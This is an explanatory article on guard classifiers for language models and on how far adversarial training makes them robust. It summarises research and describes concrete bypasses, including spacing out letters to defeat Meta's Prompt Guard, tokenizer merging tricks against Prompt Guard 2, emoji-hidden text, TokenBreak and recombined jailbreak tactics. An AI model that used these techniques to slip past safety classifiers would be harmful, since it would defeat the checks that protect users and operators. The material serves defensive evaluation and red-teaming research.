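# Adversarial training of guard models and how far its robustness gains hold

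## Guard models and what adversarial training does to them

A guard model is a classifier, separate from the main language model, that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Companies that build chatbots and other products on large language models use guards to check prompts, responses, or both, and block what the guards flag. Widely used examples are Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

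A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model or its guard allow a request that policy forbids, for instance by presenting the request as fiction. A prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to replace the instructions of its user or operator. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a jailbreak as a user's attack on the model's designer and a prompt injection as an outsider's attack on the user. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel-planning agent that opens a review site where someone has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside server.

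Adversarial training means training a classifier on inputs made to fool it, with their correct labels. Developers of guard models report large gains in robustness from it. Whether those gains make a guard secure depends on the attacker it was tested against.

### From a prompt to a decision

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to take an input in four parts: a policy with numbered categories of forbidden content, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The guard's output begins with "safe" or "unsafe". In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the reply recommends stealing one from the zoo. The guard labels the user's question "safe". When it is given the full exchange and told to judge the reply, it outputs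 "unsafe" and the number of the category for criminal planning.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the guard's score is the probability it gives "unsafe" as the first token of its answer. The operator sets a threshold, the score at which the system starts to block. Suppose the tiger question scores 0.04 (an invented value). The system passes the question to the main model if the threshold is 0.5 but refuses it if the threshold is 0.03, even though the guard is the same.

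A guard can separate attacks from harmless prompts well overall and still miss most attacks at a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable. Chennabasappa and colleagues compared two versions of Prompt Guard on a private English benchmark. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, was 0.987 for the old version and 0.98 for the new one. With thresholds set so that each version flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the old version caught 21.2% of the attacks and the new one 97.5%. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a detector had trouble with one family of attacks at a threshold of 0.25 but caught all of it at 0.03, with no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts. The paper suggests varying the threshold with the attack, which requires the operator to know what kind of attack is coming.

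### Encoders, generative guards and exchange classifiers

The smallest guards are encoders, which turn a text into a vector and the vector into one score per label, without generating any text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta made the first Prompt Guard by fine-tuning an 86-million-parameter encoder to detect jailbreaks and injections. The 22-million-parameter version of its successor, Prompt Guard 2, takes about 19 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on a data-centre GPU. Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect the form of an attack, such as phrases that cancel earlier instructions or text that imitates the system's own formatting, and not bluntly worded requests for something dangerous. The labels also need careful interpretation. *PromptShield* (2025), a paper on another detector, reports that the first Prompt Guard classed a plain "hello!" as an injection, and that Prompt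 Guard's developers described its "jailbreak" label as closer to the usual meaning of prompt injection.

Generative guards such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are language models that write out their verdict. Llama Guard's input includes a policy that lists the unsafe categories, so "unsafe" means unsafe under that policy. To train the model to follow the policy it is given, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the conversation's label to "safe".

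The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, added a third label, "controversial", for content on which policies disagree. Strict mode counts it as unsafe and loose mode as safe, so the choice of mode works like a coarse threshold. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts, the largest version has an F1 score (which combines the share of harmful prompts it flags with the share of its flags that are correct) of 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, another benchmark, it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The report's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each benchmark, but an operator has to choose one mode in advance, and either mode alone averages about 86 over the same seven benchmarks.

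A response can also look harmless when read without its prompt. If a user has told the model to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, a classifier that receives only the output has no information about what those words stand for. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic therefore use an exchange classifier, which scores the response in the context of its prompt while the main model is still generating it. For their comparison, they set the thresholds so that the system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

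### Counting errors and counting attacks

Unsafe recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Both are calculated per prompt, but an attacker usually tries more than one. The query budget is the number of attempts an attacker may make against the target for each goal. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which at least one attempt succeeds within that budget. The counts below are invented and cover one guard, 100 harmful goals with ten differently worded attempts at each, and 1,000 harmless prompts.

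| Unit | Total | Flagged | Let through | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | Unsafe recall 95% |
| Harmless prompts | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | False positive rate 2% |
| Harmful goals, budget of 1 | 100 | 95 | 5 | ASR 5% |
| Harmful goals, budget of 10 | 100 | 60 (all ten attempts) | 40 (at least one attempt) | ASR 40% |

So the same guard has a recall of 95% but fails to stop the attacker on 40% of the goals. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the guard, the ASR after $k$ attempts would be $1 - 0.95^k$, which is about 40% at ten attempts and over 99% at a hundred. Real attempts are not independent. The ASR rises more slowly if the guard blocks some goals however they are worded, and faster if the attacker learns from refusals.

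The table counts a success as soon as the guard lets a prompt through. In a complete system, the main model must also comply. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a framework that trains a guard against an evolving attacker, defines separate success rates for the guard and the model. ASR also doesn't distinguish between one trick that worked everywhere and a different trick each time. A guard may stop universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that defeat the safeguards on most questions in a domain, and still fail against attacks that use a different trick for each goal.

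Published ASR figures often measure something else. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) notes that ASR typically means the share of attempts that succeed. *Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026) computes it as one minus the detection rate on 282 fixed prompts, so it carries the same information as recall. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike quantities. The same guard could easily have an ASR of 2% with one attempt per goal and 40% with a thousand.

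### Training against the worst rewrite

The usual mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from work on images by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Rewritten for a guard, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\tilde{x}\in A(x)} L\big(G_\theta(\tilde{x}),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is its true label, with each pair drawn from a collection $\mathcal{D}$. $G_\theta$ is the guard with parameters $\theta$, and $A(x)$ is the set of allowed rewrites of $x$. The loss $L$ is large when the guard is confidently wrong. The common cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the guard gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

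The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed rewrite on which the guard does worst. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ so that the guard labels even this rewrite correctly. The average also includes harmless prompts. For those, the worst rewrite is the disguised benign prompt (a harmless request in the style of a jailbreak) that the guard is most likely to flag.

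If the loss stays small at the true maximum, no allowed rewrite of those prompts fools the guard. This guarantee covers only rewrites inside $A(x)$, and establishing it requires a search that finds the true maximum.

The search for adversarial prompts covers only some of the possible attacks on a guard. During training, Qi and colleagues try a limited number of disguises on each prompt, stop at the first that the guard misclassifies, and otherwise keep the last one. Their attacker has some 200 disguise strategies and can chain up to three, which gives roughly 8 million sequences, too many to try on every prompt. The loss that training reduces can therefore be well below the true worst case. Qi and colleagues also train on the original prompt with equal weight, to preserve performance on ordinary inputs. Static augmentation adds a fixed set of adversarial prompts to the training data once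 and does not search against the guard during training. An attack-and-retrain loop repeats the search against each new version of the guard.

### Which rewrites count

For images, $A(x)$ is easy to write down. Mądry and colleagues allow each pixel to change by at most a small fixed amount. A picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat, so the label carries over without further checks, and pixel values vary smoothly enough for gradients to guide the search. (Their many restarts of that search ended at similar losses, some evidence that it came close to the maximum.)

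Text has no such small step. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that any change of wording is visible, and a single word can reverse the meaning. They sort the possible limits on a rewrite into meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. They examined two attacks on text classifiers that replaced words with supposed synonyms. One rewrite changed a film review's "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". Human judges rated how well the rewrites preserved meaning on a five-point scale, and the two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the minimum of 4 that the researchers had set. When the researchers tightened the checks on meaning and grammar for one of the attacks, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so much of the classifiers' apparent weakness had come from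 invalid rewrites.

The usual automatic check is a similarity score from another model, but *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that adversarial inputs may exploit flaws in the check itself.

Jailbreak writers face even fewer limits. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) distinguishes an attacker who must alter a given input while keeping its content from one who may submit any input that carries a certain payload. A jailbreak writer is the second kind. The prompt can be ten times longer than the plain request, ungrammatical, or obviously strange, as long as the main model can still recover the request. The remaining limit is intent preservation, which requires a rewritten prompt to ask for the same thing and keep its true label. Qi and colleagues write this condition as a function that equals 1 if the harmful intent survives and 0 otherwise,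 and only rewrites that score 1 count as attacks.

In practice, a person or a model has to compute that function. A check that is too strict throws away real attacks, while one that is too lax lets prompts that no longer contain a harmful request into training with the label "unsafe", which teaches the guard to flag harmless text.

### Three kinds of access

In most static tests, the attacker takes old jailbreak prompts that worked elsewhere and replays them unchanged. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), for example, bases a claim of robustness on a published jailbreak dataset. The 282 prompts in Lin and colleagues' test came from attacks on a different model, Vicuna-13B, and were not aimed at the guard under test. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), by contrast, warns that its results with fixed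 attack templates do not guarantee robustness against an attacker who adapts.

An attacker who can query the guard submits a prompt, looks at the result and revises the prompt. Nasr and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the guard returns its score, the attacker can tell that a new wording lowered it from 0.9 to 0.7, even though the system blocked both versions. If the attacker sees only the final decision, the two refusals look the same and the search is slower.

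An attacker who holds a guard's weights can compute gradients, which show how each part of the input affects the score, and can run the guard privately without limit. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known gradient-based attack, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a 20-token suffix. So many queries would be conspicuous on a hosted service, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, suggest restricting users who often trigger the monitors. Meta and the Qwen Team have published the weights of their guards, so attackers can run those guards on their own computers, where nobody can impose such restrictions.

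Researchers differ on how much effort they assume an attacker will make. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power, and they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. Shah and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, treat red-teaming (authorised attacks on one's own system) partly as a way to measure how difficult misuse is. They would give testers full knowledge of the safeguards or loosened thresholds, since real attackers may try much harder than testers do. Operators have good reason to value a guard that makes misuse harder, but calling a guard robust in a paper implies more than added difficulty.

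Retraining a guard changes its parameters $\theta$, and therefore which rewrites it handles worst. High recall on old jailbreaks shows that the guard has learned those prompts and perhaps similar ones. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against a particular guard after it has been finalised, so it targets the new weak points. Using adaptive attacks, Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, though the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. The question for adversarial training of guards is whether gains measured with replayed prompts hold against an attacker who can query the retrained guard, or one who has its weights.

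## Finding gaps in a guard's training data, shown on Meta's Prompt Guard

Meta released Prompt-Guard-86M, the first version of Prompt Guard, in July 2024 alongside its Llama 3.1 models. By 29 July the security company Robust Intelligence had found it could get almost any harmful prompt past the guard by putting a space between the letters and deleting the punctuation. The company found this weakness by looking for what the guard's training had left unchanged from its base model. Anyone can repeat that search on a guard if its weights and those of its base model are public.

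### Comparing a guard with its base model

Prompt Guard is a fine-tuned version of mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder from Microsoft. An encoder first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token of the text. The model card, Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), lists 192 million parameters in these embeddings and 86 million in the rest of the network. Fine-tuning mostly changes the embeddings of tokens that appear in the training examples and help predict the label. If an embedding has hardly changed, the guard may have learned little about that token from the examples.

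Robust Intelligence's *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier* (2024) compares the old and new vectors for every token that the two models share. It measures the change by mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between the vectors' entries. Averaged over all these tokens, the error was below 0.0003. The vectors for words such as "poem", "passage" and "news" changed most ("poem" features in a known attack that makes a chatbot repeat the word forever). The vectors for single English letters, emojis and other symbols barely changed.

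This doesn't prove that there is a gap, because letters may occur equally often in harmful and harmless text, and fine-tuning also changes the layers above the embeddings. To check, the researchers took 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. Prompt Guard flagged all 450 in their original form and only one of them (0.2%) after the spacing. The researchers needed the model's weights to find this weakness, but an attacker can exploit it without them, using the same change and one attempt per prompt.

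Such a simple change works because the tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, in which most common words are single tokens. The guard normally receives a word like "instructions" as one or two tokens that it has learned to associate with attacks. When there are spaces between the letters, it receives twelve separate letters and would have to combine them into the word. A small encoder that saw few such examples in training has probably not learned to do this. Spacing also lengthens the input. Prompt Guard reads 512 tokens at a time, or about 100 spaced-out words of five letters each, so an operator has to split longer prompts into segments that may each contain only part of the request.

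### What the perfect starting score measured

The first Prompt Guard had three labels: benign, injection and jailbreak. The injection label covered any instruction to a language model that seemed out of place, such as an instruction on a web page to recommend a product. Meta intended this label for third-party content, where operators expect no instructions, and advised operators to filter users' messages on the jailbreak label alone. According to the documentation for DragonHPC's wrapper for the guard, *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, the injection score also counts benign instructions.

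SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* divides the 450 prompts into 433 injections and 17 jailbreaks. If those are the guard's own labels, an operator who followed Meta's advice for user messages would have blocked only 17 of the 450 unaltered prompts, or 3.8%. The perfect score would then come mostly from the injection label, which applies to nearly any instruction, including harmless ones.

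Robust Intelligence reported no results on harmless prompts, so its test gives no false positive rate. Meta reported that Prompt Guard had a recall of 97.5% and a false positive rate of 3.9% on jailbreaks from a dataset kept out of training. On a set of hidden injections, its false positive rate was 1.0%, but its recall was only 71.4%. The spacing test shows that the guard's verdict depends on the spacing between letters, but not how much useful protection an operator lost. To measure that, a tester would choose a threshold with an acceptable false positive rate on harmless traffic, then apply the same spacing to harmful and harmless prompts.

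### Whether the main model can still read the text

An altered prompt is only useful to an attacker if the main model can still understand the original request. Robust Intelligence wrote that language models understand spaced-out text. The evidence, according to SC Media, was that ChatGPT and Claude both understood a spaced-out request to reveal their hidden instructions, though both refused it. The researchers therefore showed that two models could read one altered request, but not that any of the 449 prompts would have produced a harmful answer.

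The result also depends on the model behind the guard. Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, expects operators to put a small guard like this in front of smaller, self-hosted models, since the largest models are better able to resist attacks on their own. A small model may fail to piece the letters together. The risk is probably greatest for models that can read the altered text but whose safety training included only ordinary spelling.

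### Meta's repair and Prompt Guard 2

Meta acknowledged the problem in July 2024 and began working on a fix. Robust Intelligence later became part of Cisco, and Cisco's version of the post reports that Meta has fixed the problem. Before text reaches the classifier, a "hotfix" in the wrapper documented by DragonHPC removes spaces that break up larger tokens. This protects only developers who use the wrapper, because those who load the model directly get the same weights without the extra step.

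Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in 2025 with more training data (including attacks from red-teaming earlier versions), a new training loss, a new tokenizer and only two labels, benign and malicious, according to its *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*. Meta dropped the injection label as "too broad to be useful". Since Prompt Guard 2 isn't meant to flag bluntly worded harmful requests, repeating the 2024 test on it would be weak evidence of whether the spacing problem is gone.

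The new loss is aimed at false positives. It adds a penalty based on a quantity called energy. For a classifier with two labels, the usual definition is

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{f_b(x)} + e^{f_m(x)}\right)$$

where $f_b$ and $f_m$ are the raw scores for "benign" and "malicious" before the classifier turns them into probabilities. Suppose a harmless prompt gets raw scores of 8 and −2 (invented values). Its energy is about −8, and its probability of being benign is above 0.999. With scores of 1 and −1, the energy is about −1.1 and the probability 0.88. Both prompts pass at a threshold of 0.5, but Meta penalises large negative energies on benign prompts, so training pushes the guard away from the first pair of scores. The purpose is to stop it from fitting its harmless training examples too closely and then misjudging harmless text of an unfamiliar kind.

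Meta credits this loss with the second version's much higher recall at a 1% false positive rate. The smaller model catches 88.7% of attacks at that rate, about nine percentage points fewer than the larger one. The model card also lists an AUC of 0.998 for the larger model, while the LlamaFirewall paper lists 0.98. If the card is right, the model's overall ability to separate attacks from benign text improved slightly. The card gives no detection rate for spaced or fragmented text, the weakness the new tokenizer was supposed to address.

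Chester, a security engineer at SpecterOps, found that the new tokenizer had created a different problem. The tokenizer deletes all spaces before it splits the text, then chooses the most probable way to divide the resulting string. This rejoins spaced-out letters, but it also makes "now here" and "nowhere" the same string. Chester chose neighbouring words so that the tokenizer merged parts of them and no longer produced the tokens that usually trigger the guard. Prompt Guard 2 rated two of these prompts 82% and 99% likely to be safe. Qwen 2.5, a language model with a different kind of tokenizer, could still interpret the first. Chester also got confident "safe" verdicts by breaking up words with a character other than a space.

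Chester had the weights and used a tool that showed which tokens drove each verdict. He tried only a handful of prompts, reported no success rate, and acknowledged that he had no reliable way to make prompts that the main model would also follow. His tests show that the tokenizer repair has a weakness, but not how often an attacker could exploit it. The new loss may also have side effects, since Zenity Labs connects it with another bypass that worked better on the larger version.

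In *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta tells developers to move to the new version. The first version is still available, and its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, listed about 4.5 million downloads in September 2026.

### Similar gaps in other detectors

Other detectors were also vulnerable. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors, including the first Prompt Guard, on 476 injections and 78 jailbreaks. They altered the prompts using 12 ways of changing characters and 8 automated methods that change words or spelling and use the detector's responses to refine the result. Each cell below gives the ASR for injections, then for jailbreaks. ASR here is the share of altered prompts that the detector labelled benign, averaged over the methods.

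| Detector | Detection before changes | ASR, character methods | ASR, automated methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 58.9% / 89.7% | 72.0% / 60.2% | 62.9% / 13.0% |
| Protect AI v1 | 38.3% / 98.7% | 77.3% / 51.4% | 95.2% / 24.4% |
| Protect AI v2 | 84.2% / not tested | 20.3% / not tested | 67.9% / not tested |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 99.9% / 100% | 70.4% / 73.1% | 2.8% / 12.7% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 99.1% / 100% | 88.0% / 91.7% | 14.8% / 35.6% |
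| NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect | not tested / 87.2% | not tested / 72.5% | not tested / 65.2% |

Prompt Guard withstood the automated methods well but the character methods badly, which fits the earlier finding that its training had covered words but not letters. The researchers merged its injection and jailbreak labels, so its high starting scores again come from the broad setting. Protect AI's first version already missed about 62% of unaltered injections, so most of its 77.3% miss rate on altered ones was probably not due to the character changes. Version 2 missed about 16% of unaltered injections and 20.3% of altered ones. Much of the apparent gain in robustness between the versions therefore comes from better detection of ordinary injections.

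Averages also understate what a persistent attacker could do. One of the 12 character methods, which hides text inside emojis, had an ASR of 100% on both datasets. An attacker who tried all 12 methods on each prompt could therefore get every prompt past every detector in the study. The main model might not act on the altered prompts, however. Hackett and colleagues checked some themselves but called for more rigorous measurement of whether they still worked.

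Keeping a guard's weights private gives limited protection if attackers can study a similar guard. Of the six detectors, only Azure Prompt Shield had private weights, and it returns a verdict without a score. When the researchers used Protect AI v2, which has public weights, to identify the words most worth changing, seven of the eight automated methods became more effective against Azure on injections. One method's success rate rose from 65.3% to 73.1%.

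### How much the tokenizer matters

In *TokenBreak*, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) tested the tokenizer's role more directly on nine classifiers, one for each combination of three tasks and three common tokenizer types, with 1,000 samples each. Their attack makes small changes to the start of influential words and uses the classifier's confidence score to choose among them. They also tested a fix that needs no retraining, which splits the text with a Unigram tokenizer and then converts the pieces into the classifier's own vocabulary. The figures are the shares of initially detected samples that the attack got past the classifier.

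| Task | BPE | BPE, repaired | WordPiece | WordPiece, repaired | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Spam | 4.3% | 4.1% | 78.9% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| Toxicity | 25.3% | 18.9% | 76.1% | 22.9% | 0.0% |

BPE and WordPiece build tokens from left to right, so an extra character at the start of a word can change every token after it. Unigram compares the probabilities of different ways to split the whole word, and often separates the extra character and leaves the original word intact.

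The zeros are limited evidence about tokenizers because each cell covers a single model, and the classifiers also differ in architecture and training. The Unigram injection detector caught only 35.6% of the injections even before the attack. Prompt Guard belongs to the DeBERTa family, which Schulz and colleagues associate with Unigram, yet spacing defeated its first version almost completely. A Unigram tokenizer resists this particular attack, but not character changes in general.

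Here too, there is little evidence that altered injections remain usable. Schulz and colleagues gave two of them to a small Qwen model, which interpreted both much like the originals. It refused one and translated the other literally into French, so neither attack succeeded.

### Three ways to repair a gap

Developers can normalise text before classification, add altered text to the training data, or change the tokenizer. None of these studies compares all three on the same guard, so the evidence for choosing between them is indirect.

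Normalisation takes the least work, because it needs some code and no retraining. It works well for changes that software can reverse with certainty, such as full-width letters. Other changes are ambiguous, since a "1" may stand for an "l", an "i" or the number one. Mindgard's *Preprocess Input Text* recommends broader steps, including spelling correction and detection of unknown words and look-alike characters. Each of these can damage legitimate text. Removing accents turns the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already), and joining up separated letters can corrupt tables or code. The guard may also judge different text from what the main model receives. Operators can avoid this by passing the normalised version to both, but then the main model also receives any damaged text.

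Training on altered text takes more work, since developers need new examples and a training run, but it doesn't change the user's text. Hackett and colleagues think that differences in training data probably explain much of the variation between detectors. It is hard to predict which alterations the guard will learn to detect, because one trained on spaced letters may still miss upside-down ones. The examples must also include harmless text with the same alterations, or the guard may learn to treat strange formatting as unsafe.

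A new tokenizer can handle a whole class of changes at once. It usually takes the most work, because a base model learns its embeddings for one vocabulary, and a developer who wants another may have to start from a different base model. The translation step avoids that work but is less effective. It reduced TokenBreak's average success rate across the six BPE and WordPiece classifiers from 33.1% to 12.6%, but Schulz and colleagues do not report a false positive rate for the repaired versions. A new way of splitting text can also create new ambiguities, as it did in Prompt Guard 2.

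Normalisation is a sensible first repair for an obvious, reversible change like spacing. Training is better suited to changes that software cannot undo safely. A new tokenizer makes most sense when a developer is already replacing the base model.

### Finding gaps before retraining

A developer can look for such gaps in five steps:

1. Set the labels and threshold to the values that operators will use, then measure recall and the false positive rate on unaltered prompts.
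2. Compare the guard's embeddings with those of its base model, list the kinds of token that barely changed, and check how often they appear in the training data with each label.
3. Write a test alteration for each suspected gap and apply it to both harmful and harmless prompts. Report the results for each alteration separately, because an average can hide one that always works.
4. Give the altered harmful prompts to the main model and discard those from which it can no longer recover the request.
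5. Choose a repair for each remaining gap, keep some alterations out of training to test the result, and repeat the search on the repaired guard.

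## Collecting real jailbreak attempts and retraining on them

Comparing a guard with its base model reveals only the gaps that a developer thinks to test. Users try things developers haven't thought of, so many teams also collect jailbreaks from actual use. They gather traffic, find the attacks in it, label them, remove near-duplicates, retrain the guard, and test it on traffic from a later period. Finding and labelling the attacks are the hardest steps, because nearly all traffic is harmless and the existing guard usually determines which prompts people review.

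### Finding rare examples in ordinary traffic

OpenAI built its moderation classifier this way, although it detects sexual, hateful, violent, harassing and self-harm content rather than jailbreaks. Examples of what its developers were looking for were also rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Someone who labelled 10,000 random prompts could expect to find about four involving self-harm and two containing hateful threats.

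Their solution was active learning, in which the current model helps to choose the examples that people label next. They drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information, and scored every text with the latest version of the classifier. They then picked texts for labelling in three ways:

- at random, so that part of the training data kept the proportions of real traffic;
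- from texts with a high score in some category, which were likely to be undesired;
- from texts with a score close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

After labelling, they retrained the classifier and repeated the process. Active learning captured up to 22 times as many undesired examples and improved performance on rare categories by up to a factor of ten. However, a harmful text that the classifier scores at 0.01 is neither high-scoring nor uncertain, so it reaches a labeller only if it is picked in the random sample.

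Rarity also makes bad labels hard to notice. A labeller who marked every prompt "safe" would agree with an auditor on more than 99.9% of prompts in the self-harm category. Markov and colleagues therefore audited ten texts per category that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to check the labels in the other half. If more than 30% of an audited sample of disagreements were labelling errors, they had people relabel all the disagreements.

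Public datasets were a poor substitute for OpenAI's own traffic, where texts were longer and often contained worked examples for the language model to imitate. Public data helped train the first version, but the researchers warn that it may reduce performance once a developer has enough well-labelled traffic. Developers without their own traffic must still start from public sources, each of which has gaps.

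### What chat logs, forums and bounties contain

ToxicChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are collections of real conversations with chatbots. ToxicChat is fairly small and has human labels, while the other two contain about a million conversations each. All three show how ordinary people write, so they are useful for harmless examples as well as attacks. But their users chose to talk to a public research service, which an attacker who wants to keep a working jailbreak secret has good reason to avoid.

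The apparently harmless part of a log may also contain attacks. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) wanted harmless prompts from WildChat. They generated a reply to each prompt with Mistral, an open-weight language model, and ran the replies through OpenAI's moderation service. They then read the 1,200 prompts that had produced a toxic reply and found 54 jailbreaks. Labelling the whole collection "safe" would have trained the guard to let those 54 through. The check would still have missed jailbreaks that didn't work on Mistral.

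Forums show which attacks people recommend to each other. JailbreakHub collects prompts from Discord, Reddit and two prompt-sharing sites, posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Piet and colleagues started with 3,219 of its prompts marked as jailbreaks and had 2,674 after removing duplicates. Only about 900 of these were jailbreaks that could be used with any harmful request. Most of the rest were long role-play scenarios written to get explicit content, and some were harmless. JailbreakHub's creators did not design it for training detectors, and a guard trained on its original labels could easily learn to treat role-play as an attack.

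Bug bounties pay skilled people to find new attacks. 0DIN, a company that runs such a programme, collects jailbreaks that security researchers have used against commercial language models. Silverstein, Golub and colleagues, in *SusFactor*, trained a 560-million-parameter encoder on 68,935 prompts, of which 3,426 (5%) came from the bounty programme and the rest from public datasets. They tested it on 338 successful attacks published with JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, and on the benchmark's 100 harmless prompts. SusFactor missed 12.1% of these fixed attack prompts (reported as its attack success rate, or ASR) and flagged 9.0% of the harmless ones. Prompt Guard 2 missed 23.7% and flagged 4.0%. The two had similar AUCs (0.954 and 0.946, with overlapping confidence intervals), so SusFactor's lower miss rate may be largely due to where its threshold is set.

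When the researchers left out the bounty data, the ASR rose to 77.5%. Part of that increase is also a threshold effect, since the false positive rate fell to 1.0%. But the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from 0.954 to 0.733, so the bounty data improved the separation between attacks and harmless prompts. The improvement was largest for attacks with machine-optimised suffixes. Without the bounty data, the guard missed 86.3% of GCG attacks, compared with 31.9% of attacks from PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite the request in fluent prose.

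The experiment by Silverstein and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that bounty reports supply something synthetic data cannot. The bounty data include suffixes in the style of GCG, a method published in 2023, and a few thousand machine-generated suffixes might have helped just as much. The researchers did not train a version on such suffixes for comparison, and they ran each of their two versions only once.

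Bounties supply attacks but not the ordinary prompts that a guard must distinguish from them. 0DIN calculates that if 1% of prompts are attacks, about nine in ten of SusFactor's alerts will be false. 0DIN advises operators to block automatically only above a strict threshold and to send prompts with middling scores to human reviewers. Silverstein and colleagues plan to retrain monthly or quarterly, and the reviewers' decisions could serve as labels for the next round.

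### Extracting tactics and recombining them

Most logged jailbreaks combine several tricks. A developer can separate the tricks and combine them in new ways, which produces far more training examples than the log contains. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) does this with LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

The researchers began with single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation service had flagged the prompt or the reply. To remove plain requests, they gave the prompts to a language model with light safety training and kept those whose replies Llama Guard classified as harmful. They read around 200 of the roughly 16,850 remaining prompts and defined 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to separate the underlying request from the tactics in all the remaining prompts and describe any new tactics it found. This produced 105,438 descriptions, which they grouped by similarity into 5,688 clusters. Tactics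 that earlier work had not systematically documented include opening with a content warning and presenting the request as humour.

An earlier collection of 666 jailbreak templates yielded only 510 clusters. But the logs contributed about 25 times as many prompts, and the average number of tactics per prompt was similar (6.3 in the logs and 6.6 in the templates). The greater variety in the logs therefore seems to come from their size, not from more elaborate individual prompts.

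To compose a new attack, the system samples several tactics and asks a language model to rewrite a plain harmful request with them. Two classifiers then discard rewrites that have drifted off topic or are no longer risky. The method found a working attack against GPT-4 for 79.9% of 159 harmful requests, about the same as PAIR's 78.6%, but it found more varied attacks. Its success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five distinct attacks within 30 attempts averaged 60.1%, compared with 44.9% for PAIR. Variety matters for training because a guard trained on many copies of one trick learns little about other tricks. These attacks targeted language models with no separate guard, so the figures don't show how many would get past one.

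The same method produced WildJailbreak, a public training set of 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses. It contains plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of them, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. SusFactor's developers took 40,000 of their training prompts from it. They report an AUC of 0.878 on WildGuardTest, the test portion of the related WildGuardMix dataset, but its prompts resemble WildJailbreak's closely enough that the score is weak evidence of how well SusFactor detects unfamiliar attacks.

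### How quickly a fixed guard becomes outdated

Piet and colleagues needed dated attacks to measure how jailbreaks change over time, so they used 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreak templates during 2023. For each day they sampled ten jailbreaks from the site's 76 usable templates, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, and inserted a different harmful request into each. The dates of these attacks are therefore estimates based on votes, not records of when anyone used them. With the attacks from JailbreakHub and WildChat, the dataset had about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts over ten months.

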